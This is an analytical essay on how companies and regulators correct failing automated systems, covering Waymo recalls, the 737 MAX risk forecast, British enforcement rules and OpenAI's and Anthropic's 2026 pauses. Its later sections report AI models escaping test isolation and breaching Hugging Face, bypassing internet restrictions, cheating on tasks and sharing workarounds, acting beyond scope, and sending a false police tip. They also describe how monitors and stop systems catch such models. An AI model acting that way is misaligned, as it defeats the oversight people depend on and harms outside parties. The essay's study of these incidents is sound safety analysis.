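Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do, and by mid-September most of its cars were using it. The cars already had features for making way for priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a notice it had to file with America's road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. An analyst who reviewed the predictions and the priority features separately might well have approved both.

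Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and carried on. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee approved an urgent fix, which Waymo installed on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed the notice on 10 December. It owned all the cars and had already updated them, so none had to go back to a garage. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

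This was fairly quick for an urgent patch, but containment went less well. On 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo told it on 5 November that the updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. Four days after the district's request, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district spokesman told CBS News that the company had refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

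The public filings describe the software but not Waymo's safety case, so outsiders have to guess which claim had failed. One violation would disprove a claim that the cars always stay stopped for a school bus, but 19 might not disprove a claim that they do so more reliably than people. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers at this (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

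The Austin school district's police instead compared how often Waymo and human drivers repeated the offence. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, an assistant chief conceded that two dozen violations were a small part of the more than 7,000 that the department had issued to all drivers. But about 98% of the people who received one that autumn did not receive a second, whereas Waymo's cars all share the same software, which had repeated the offence many times. Both comparisons are reasonable, and a good safety case would have specified beforehand which standard the company intended to meet.

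### One cause or several

By 20 November, Austin alone had recorded at least 19 violations, while Waymo had traced 12 citations to the fault. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If the first of these happened in May, software released in August cannot have caused it. These records suggested that there was more than one cause of the cars passing school buses.

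On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, described the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

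The November update had kept the software from putting traffic flow ahead of staying stopped for a bus, but it could not prevent a remote assistant from giving the car a wrong answer. If analysts had treated the omission as a class of failures, "a stopped car sets off again while the bus is loading", they would have asked who or what can make a stopped car move. An STPA diagram would have included the remote assistants, and the team could have asked what happens when one of them is wrong. This is easier to see in hindsight, but Waymo already knew that its cars relied on people's answers in uncertain situations.

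In early December, Waymo and the school district tested two of Waymo's cars for four hours in the district's car park, using seven district buses from different manufacturers. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. The test could show whether a car recognised each type of bus, but not how it would behave in traffic with a busy remote assistant. By the rule of three, even 100 perfect stops would be compatible with a failure rate of one in 33 encounters.

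In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman wrote that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem and that he expected the NTSB's final report to take one to two years. Talk1370 reported at least one more violation, on 25 March, which the NTSB added to its investigation.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the fix, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents the agency had counted happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March (Khaleej Times, *US opens probe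 into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

A query lets NHTSA ask questions. It is not a finding, though it may lead to a demand for another recall. The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

The fact that most incidents came after the fix does not show whether the fix lowered their rate. Cars drove with the fault for about eight weeks before the fix was complete, and NHTSA could count incidents for many months afterwards. Suppose there were 15 incidents in those eight weeks and 25 in the following 50. Most of them came after the fix, yet the weekly rate fell from about 2 to 0.5. Waymo's update may therefore have done what its engineers intended. The later incidents do show that cars kept passing school buses, and anyone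 claiming that the problem was solved would have to explain them.

### How long a clean record has to be

The recall notice mentions "successful validation" of the fix but gives no rate by which anyone could judge it later. Suppose that Waymo had promised fewer than 0.2 violations a week in Austin, or about one every five weeks. If violations happen at random, the rule of three works for weeks as it does for sessions, so Waymo could make the claim after a clean run of:

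3 / 0.2 = 15 weeks

Fifteen weeks without a violation, starting on 17 November, would have ended on 2 March, or later if the count left out school holidays. A single violation in that time would have raised the requirement to about 24 weeks. Showing that the rate is below a lower limit takes proportionately longer. For a limit of 0.02 a week, Waymo would need 150 clean weeks, or about four school years.

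Showing that a remedy has failed takes much less time than showing that it has worked. Austin recorded its twentieth violation by 1 December and four more by 12 January. At a true rate of 0.2 a week, the chance of five or more violations in those eight weeks is about 2%. If Waymo and the district had agreed on that rate in November, they would have known by mid-January that the remedy had not met it. NHTSA opened its query ten months later.

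Waymo's clean record since March looks better by the same measure. Excluding the summer holidays, it covers about 20 school weeks by early November, enough to support a rate below roughly 0.15 citations a week. However, not every violation leads to a citation, and the first known event, in September 2025, did not lead to one. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but a district without them would miss most violations, so the citation rate is most informative in places that can detect violations.

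Counting encounters can speed up the proof. Waymo has said that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week nationwide. If the number were 3,000, 15 weeks without a failure would mean 45,000 encounters and would support a failure rate below 1 in 15,000. But Waymo would have to detect every encounter and judge each one correctly, and the car on 12 January passed a bus because somebody had misjudged the encounter.

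### Flooded roads

Waymo handled a later failure in a different order, restricting where and when its cars could drive before it had a final remedy. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day Waymo narrowed its operating limits, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away when and where they might meet a flooded road with a higher speed limit. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 cars. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall notice in May, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

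Waymo had kept its cars running while engineers looked for the cause of the school bus failures. After the flood, it first kept cars away from the hazard, which let the engineers take their time. This restriction also disrupted less service than the one Austin's school district had requested. Rain heavy enough to flood a fast road is rare in most places, while the district had asked Waymo to stop driving for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. Still, limiting driving near schools at those times would have been a smaller loss than suspending service across the city, and the district might have accepted it.

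Tight limits still depend on a correct description of the hazard. The recall concerned faster roads, but flooded San Francisco streets trapped Waymo's cars that November. The omitted hazard may therefore have been wider than the one the recall described.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Because the tests ran with reduced safeguards and not in a product that customers were using, the incident provides no evidence of how often deployed models fail this way. But OpenAI had assumed that isolation would contain the models during testing, and its response shows how a company corrects a mistaken assumption.

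In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after an outage, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI did not stop the runs until 19 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting.

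The work of 5 July repaired the infrastructure but did not correct the assumption that models of this ability would stay inside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of that response did not appreciate what the agents had been doing. A written claim that "no agent in these tests can reach the internet", with a named owner, would at least have given the team in May something to mark as false.

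After July, OpenAI looked for a class of failure and identified four patterns: cheating to score well, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The second pattern is especially instructive because an analyst might have thought of the hazard by asking what a capable, persistent agent would do with an impossible task, without knowing anything about the network. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main evaluation, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop.

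The company also found that it had not turned on protections it already had. Neither its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, nor the safeguards around its public products were running during these evaluations. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI no longer relies on isolation alone. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Safety depends mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own alignment once it has wider access.

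Other changes address the slow response. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Its September guidelines on safety cases for training go further by saying that several senior managers should review each case and that any one of them can veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. The run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express adds that OpenAI wants developers to store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, which would help investigators after another unexpected failure. The company also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

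OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded incident. According to Business Today, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The test was necessary, since a monitor that missed the original incident would be useless. But it was easy to pass, because OpenAI had tuned the monitors during its investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved.

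A new incident in September gives better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet again, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Nobody had designed the monitors around that event, but it belonged to the class of failure that OpenAI had just been studying, so it did not test them on something unfamiliar.

OpenAI often turns a newly discovered failure into a fixed set of test tasks, which it runs on each new generation of models to check whether the failure has returned. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that a model may recognise the test and behave differently. In one study, models that reasoned a lot about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Models with better test scores still tended to behave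 better in real use. Fixed tests can therefore help OpenAI compare one model with the next, but they are a poor guide to how often either will fail.

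## Deciding whether to restrict, fix or stop a system

While engineers repair a system, somebody has to decide what it may do, usually without knowing how common the failure is. Suppose the AI company behind the pharmacy's assistant rents the same model to other pharmacies and health apps, whose customers together hold a million conversations a day with it. Reviewers read a random 50,000 of these and find one in which the assistant congratulated somebody on stopping a prescribed medicine. With 90% confidence, the true rate is between one in a million and one in 10,000. Engineers need 14 days to fix the model. In the meantime, the company can keep the service running as normal, stop it, or restrict it to a tenth of its usual traffic.

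| Choice for the 14 days | Failures if the rate is one in a million | Failures if the rate is one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 14 | 1,400 |
| Cut exposure by 90% | 1.4 | 140 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

Restricting the service makes a tenfold difference, but the uncertainty about the rate makes a hundredfold one.

### Three rules for an uncertain rate

Under an expected-loss rule, the company weights each possible failure rate by its probability, adds up the harm and other losses from each choice, and picks the choice with the smallest total. In the following example, the decision depends on which of two reasonable assumptions an analyst starts with. Suppose the company considers two weeks at a tenth of normal traffic to be as bad as 400 of these failures. An analyst who began by treating all rates as equally likely would, after one case in 50,000, expect 560 failures in the fortnight. Restricting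 the service would prevent about 500 of them, so the company should restrict it. An analyst who began by treating every order of magnitude as equally likely would expect 280 failures. Restricting the service would prevent about 250, so the company should keep running it at normal traffic.

The calculation is still useful because it gives a break-even rate. Restricting the service is worthwhile if the failure happens more often than once in about 31,500 conversations. Now that the company knows what to look for, it can gather evidence on the rate by using software to search another 100,000 conversations for customers who mention stopping a medicine. Pharmacists need to read only those conversations. They should find about ten more cases if the highest rate is correct, and probably none if the lowest is. Restricting the service for the day or two this takes would cost far less than restricting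 it for the whole fortnight.

Under a precautionary rule, the company acts as if the worst plausible rate were true until evidence rules it out, so it stops the system at once. But stopping has bad outcomes too. If the assistant warns one customer in 50,000 off a dangerous combination of medicines, customers miss 280 warnings during a two-week stop. Precaution makes most sense where the possible harm has no upper limit. Mowshowitz makes this distinction when he discusses AI agents that interfere with other people's systems during training. He would accept some interference if the damage stayed well within the developer's ability to pay, and the developer did pay, but he considers damage that might "wreck the internet" very different.

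Under a proportionate rule, the company takes the mildest step that brings the risk down to an accepted level. Suppose the company and a regulator had agreed to accept two such failures a day. At the lowest rate there is one a day, so no step is needed. At the highest there are 100 a day, and even a 90% cut leaves ten, so the company would have to cut exposure by 98%. The rule depends on an agreed number, and a number negotiated after the failure has appeared will probably suit whoever is in a hurry. Cutting exposure also protects only the people it keeps out. Those who can still use the assistant face the same risk per conversation as before, which a daily total doesn't show.

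### The fleet risk method and the 737 MAX

America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a form of expected-loss calculation when a fault turns up in aircraft already in service. FlightGlobal gives its name as the Transport Aircraft Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. In outline, the analysts:

1. describe the fault and the chain of events that leads from it to an accident;
2. estimate how often the fault occurs, and how often it then ends in an accident despite the crew's efforts;
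3. multiply by the flying that the affected fleet will do over the rest of its life, which gives the fleet's risk if nobody fixes the fault;
4. work out the risk on a single flight as well, since a small fleet may have few accidents and still be dangerous to fly in;
5. repeat the calculation for the period until a fix is in place, to judge how long the aircraft may keep flying and under what restrictions.

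The core of it is one multiplication:

expected accidents = flights × P(fault on a flight) × P(accident | fault)

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after MCAS, the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, acted on a faulty sensor. On 7 November, the FAA issued a directive warning pilots about the system. In a risk analysis on 3 December, it estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, would cause 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft (Marco Eagle, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019). The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

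Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House of Representatives' transportation committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents, and asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX after this forecast. But a lifetime total grows with the size of the fleet, and the forecast covered a very large fleet of 4,800 aircraft, so the comparison means little without the other fleets' sizes. The forecast of 15 crashes also assumed that the fault would remain for 45 years, when the FAA expected a fix much sooner. The agency told Roll Call, in *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), that it had used the analysis to validate its decision to issue the November directive.

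The weaker part of the FAA's position was its estimate of how pilots would react. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the agency concluded that 99 of 100 flight crews could react successfully to an MCAS problem within ten seconds. The method multiplies its factors, so the forecast is proportional to the share of crews that fail. If ten crews in 100 failed instead of one, the forecast would rise from 15 accidents to 154. The FAA was relying on pilots' reactions both to estimate the risk and, through its directive, to control it.

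The forecast also gave the FAA a way to notice its mistake, but only after a second fatal crash. Fifteen accidents in 45 years is about one every three years. At that rate, the chance of a crash in the three months after the analysis was about 9%, and the true forecast for those months must have been much lower because airlines had received only a fraction of the 4,800 aircraft. The second crash therefore most likely meant that the estimate had been far too low. A second assessment then led the FAA to ground the fleet, according to Roll Call.

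An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later reviewed the method and made 13 recommendations for improving it. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The refusal seems strange, since the MAX analysis had prompted the review.

### Britain's Enforcement Management Model

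The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, starts from the gap between actual and accepted risk. HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* guides an inspector through a decision about a "duty holder", the company or person with the legal duty to control the risk. Simplified, the inspector:

1. decides which problems to deal with first;
2. judges the actual risk from how bad the harm could be and how likely it is, and deals at once with any serious risk of injury;
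3. finds the benchmark, which is the risk that would remain if the duty holder met the legal standard, and measures the gap;
4. reads off an initial response, which becomes stronger as the gap widens;
5. adjusts it for the duty holder's record and the wider public interest, after which a manager can review the result.

HSE's *Enforcement decision* guidance applies the proportionate rule by telling inspectors that enforcement should not be required where there is no gap. Paperwork duties are an exception, because a duty holder can break them without creating any risk. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Enforcement decision-making model* (2026) takes much the same approach, but also considers how many people the risk affects and sends serious risks down a separate "red pathway".

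The British model describes likelihood in words, whereas the FAA's method uses a forecast. For one group of substances, HSE's *Enforcement guidance framework* treats significant harm as "probable" when workers spend long periods above the official exposure limit, and as "possible" when they exceed it briefly or stay a little below it for a long time. An inspector can apply these categories without knowing how many workers will fall ill, but they are less precise than a forecast. Rates of one in a million and one in 10,000 might both count as "remote", although in the invented example the higher rate would mean almost 1,400 more failures.

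HSE states that the model does not determine enforcement in any particular case, and that a management review may change the action it first indicates. A manager could use the review to soften an awkward result, but would have to depart from the specific risk, benchmark and gap that the inspector has already written down.

### What both methods lack for AI

The FAA can count flights, and flights of the same aircraft model are much alike. Most of the conversations an AI company can count have nothing to do with the failure, so it needs to know how many customers take a prescribed medicine and might be thinking of stopping. The pharmacies may hold those conversations and have no right to share them. If a developer has publicly released a model's weights, it may not even know how many people use the model.

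Analysts also need to know how often a failure leads to harm. In the MAX analysis that figure was a judgement about crews, which may have been wrong, but crash investigators can establish what a crew did. Nobody follows up a customer who tells an assistant that she is giving up her heart tablets. She may change her mind, ask her doctor, or stop and come to no harm. If one in ten such conversations leads somebody to stop a medicine they need, 1,400 failures put 140 patients at risk, compared with one or two if the rate is one in 1,000.

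AI lacks the benchmarks that the British model needs. HSE can often use numerical exposure limits, and it settled the boundaries between its risk ranges through internal debate. No comparable limit exists for medical advice from a language model. The assistant's congratulations are a serious lapse if the benchmark is a careful pharmacist, but they may not create a gap at all if it is what the same customer would have found on a web forum. HSE uses the term "uncertain benchmarks" for cases with neither a legal standard nor any apparent guidance, which is the normal situation in AI.

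According to Anews, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in late November 2026 that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before their models cross agreed limits. The first limit would depend on how reliably developers can monitor a model. Models would be assessed by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI published. Even a reliable score would measure only how capable a model is, which does not determine how many failures a pharmacy's customers should have to accept.

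Long (2026), a doctoral student among safety engineers at the University of York, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that anyone who applies safety engineers' methods to advanced AI runs into unsolved scientific questions about how intelligence works. That may well be true of a model that could deceive its developers, but the gaps for the pharmacy's assistant are more ordinary. A regulator could fill several of them by requiring companies to count relevant conversations, follow up a sample of customers and agree a limit in advance.

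### How OpenAI decided

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a model for long tasks with a limited number of staff when new types of failure appeared that its evaluations had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. After the Hugging Face incident the same month, OpenAI paused the research work that could run code or reach the internet, then examined each workload separately to decide which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The company's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts is precautionary, because responders must pause if they are still in doubt.

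The September pause is the best-documented example, because OpenAI had a written safety case and part of it turned out to be false. On 20 September, a model in training was looking for information about the author of a blog post. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did detect the breach.

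OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. The model had sent 18 questions after its first successful test, and an expected-loss calculation based on that harm would hardly have justified stopping more than that one run. OpenAI still paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had again attacked the system itself. It treated the incident as important because it was the first since the company had strengthened its defences after July. That seems right, because the 18 questions mattered less than the discovery of a gap in a control everyone relied on. A more persistent model might have used that gap for something worse.

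OpenAI's pause in training lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports. OpenAI decided never to resume training the model involved, even though its training had already penalised the behaviour.

The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were then unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In November OpenAI introduced a central stop system called Control Room. Each time a research job asks for output from a model, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that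 it refuses every request if it breaks down. A central system is much easier to test than a separate switch in every experiment. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

### A model withheld and a power to veto

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on the trade-off behind this. A model that gives up less easily when a task meets resistance is more useful, but it is also more likely to carry on when it should ask. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness" but got worse at staying within scope.

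This was a fairly easy decision, and Altman described it as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI had found the faults in its own tests, nobody outside the company depended on the model yet, and its predecessor was less than a month old and still on sale. The company could also hope to reuse the underlying model in later versions. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a fault in a model that a billion people were already using. Jain called the company's bar for safety "extremely high", but the published statement includes no figure for it, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short.

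According to IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines on training, published the same day, would give the veto to the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers who run the training would be responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and technical staff so that it does not rest with one level of management.

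A veto makes it easier to stop a run than to continue it, which suits a decision where the worst outcome is very bad. How much protection it adds depends on how independently the veto holders judge. If each of three would independently stop 70% of the runs that ought not to go ahead, fewer than 3% of those runs would get past all of them. But they read the same safety case and work for the same company, so they may all miss the same hazard. The guidelines' automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to stop a run, but someone has to check that it works, as events in September showed.

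### Anthropic's narrower stop

OpenAI announced its first pause in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was actually stopping. Anthropic's condition is hard to apply because a company must know that a safeguard has failed before it can act. Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic had apparently not noticed it by the time it made this argument. The tip came from a small model rather than one of the company's most capable, so it does not refute the argument, but it does show that a deployed model can do something like this before its developer knows.

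*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the model in that case had instructions to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not mention ordinary forms. Anthropic could have added forms to the list, but the list might still have had other gaps. It instead suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which protected outside websites from anything a model might do there.

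The suspension stopped one kind of exposure while letting the testing continue, so it was less disruptive than a full pause. However, models may behave differently on stored pages, and evaluators might now miss failures that occur only on live websites. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but according to InfoCom, it said it made this decision independently of any safety incident.

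### Judging one's own system

A developer that decides for itself whether to pause a system bears the full cost of the pause but often only part of the harm from a failure. In the invented example, the AI company judged a fortnight's restriction to be as bad as 400 failures. Suppose the company bears all of that cost but only a tenth of the harm from each failure, through compensation and lost business. The restriction then costs the company as much as 4,000 failures. It could prevent at most 1,260, so a company that considered only its own finances would carry on without it even at the highest failure rate. This can happen without any dishonesty, if staff calculate carefully but count only the company's costs.

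Companies face commercial pressure not to restrict or stop their systems. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored, and it later cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Self-interest can also favour caution, since a company may stop a system to protect its reputation, but that motive is strongest for failures that outsiders will hear about.

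People outside the company do not hear about some incidents from the company itself. In late August, the researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found over 15,000 edits on a German programmers' website. OpenAI's agents had been using the site to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting around the company's restrictions. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the activity dated from May and that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks without making it public. The two researchers had no access to OpenAI's systems and found the edits by searching the open web.

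Insiders can respond much faster than outsiders. In September, a person was reviewing the alert within 20 minutes of the model's escape, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. No outside body could have responded that quickly or known which of hundreds of experiments shared the same fault. Requiring an outsider to approve every stop would only cause delay.

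The decision to restart is different because it can usually wait a few days. The conflict of interest is also sharpest at this point, because staff are idle and rivals are still training. In September, OpenAI chose the conditions for resuming and then judged for itself that it had met them. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review such judgements and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both belong to the organisation whose work has stopped. Voluntary practices published by American agencies in October also leave the decision to the operator. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they call for operators to check their monitors and shutdown mechanisms before restarting agents, and to resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The agencies also recommend working with outside auditors.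 In September, 22 scientists and other experts, including senior figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, asked policymakers to place auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

A sensible policy would let any of several insiders stop a system immediately, but require someone outside the company to agree before a serious stop ends. The outsider would need the incident record and the conditions for restarting, which the company should write down before there is pressure to resume. If people depend on the service, the outsider would also need a deadline for deciding, because customers are worse off each day it stays off.

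## Who can compel correction, and how they have used their powers

Few people outside an AI company can make it stop or repair a system. Those who can are mostly public officials, and each can act only after a trigger set by law, such as a defect, an injury or a breach of duty. This makes unlisted failures hard to deal with, because nobody can write a specific rule against a failure nobody has thought of. To protect the public from such a failure, an official must be able to act before anyone is hurt. America's road safety regulator comes closest to having that power.

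### Defects and permits

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their new cars meet federal standards, and no official approves the cars before they go on sale. NHTSA can intervene later if a car violates a standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. To act on a defect, NHTSA has to show that the risk is unreasonable, but it does not need a rule against the particular failure.

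An NHTSA investigation often begins with news reports or complaints from the public. If they look serious, the agency opens a preliminary investigation, which it may follow with a longer engineering study and a request for a recall. It can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses, but manufacturers usually agree to one before that happens. Afterwards, it can open a recall query to find out whether the remedy worked.

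Waymo's trouble with school buses went through most of these stages in 13 months. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the preliminary investigation began in October 2025, the recall followed that December and the recall query came in November 2026. Waymo knew of no collisions when it filed the recall, so the process started before anyone was hurt. But every state already had a law against passing a stopped school bus, which made the failure easy to recognise. The recall over flooded roads is a better test, because no federal standard covers what a driverless car should do at a flood. Waymo still decided on a recall within four days, even though the car that drove into the water was empty.

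Companies do not have to give NHTSA a safety case. The agency can demand documents during an investigation, but by then it already suspects a problem. It also requires operators of driverless cars to report crashes, but that requirement does not cover a car that passes a school bus without touching anyone. NHTSA therefore relies heavily on others who happen to be watching, such as the Austin school district with its cameras.

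The defect power also suits faults in a car better than faults in the service that supports it. When a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, a lawyer could have argued that this was human error, not a vehicle defect. The shortage of remote assistants during the San Francisco blackout is even harder to call a vehicle defect.

In California, a company needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The DMV can suspend its permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public, and the company then has to persuade the DMV that resuming is safe. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, three weeks after a Cruise car hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked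 into its path. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business 14 months after the suspension.

In that case, the DMV acted only after a serious injury. Rules it proposed in 2025 would make a safety case part of the permit application, so that officials could challenge the safety argument before an accident.

### Europe's delayed duties

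The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Four articles deal with correcting systems in sensitive uses, which the Act calls high-risk:

- **Article 20:** a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.
- **Article 72:** the provider must collect and study data on how the system performs in use.
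- **Article 73:** the provider must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.
- **Article 79:** national authorities can examine a system that presents a risk and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it.

In principle, these powers cover unlisted failures. Article 82 lets an authority demand action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. However, the powers will have little force until the rules for high-risk systems apply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments have postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. If European law treated the pharmacy's assistant as a medical device, the 2028 date would probably apply. Until then, the authorities would have to rely on medical device law to address the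 advice about heart tablets.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, require corrective steps and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide sales. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control. That duty is broad enough to cover causes of large-scale harm that nobody has described, but it would not obviously cover smaller harms, such as a few patients who stop taking their tablets.

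The AI Office can also see more of a developer's reasoning than NHTSA can. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, with their reasons for accepting the risk. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate the model. Before August, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access. It met Anthropic four or five times about the company's Mythos model without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

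### Questions from Brussels

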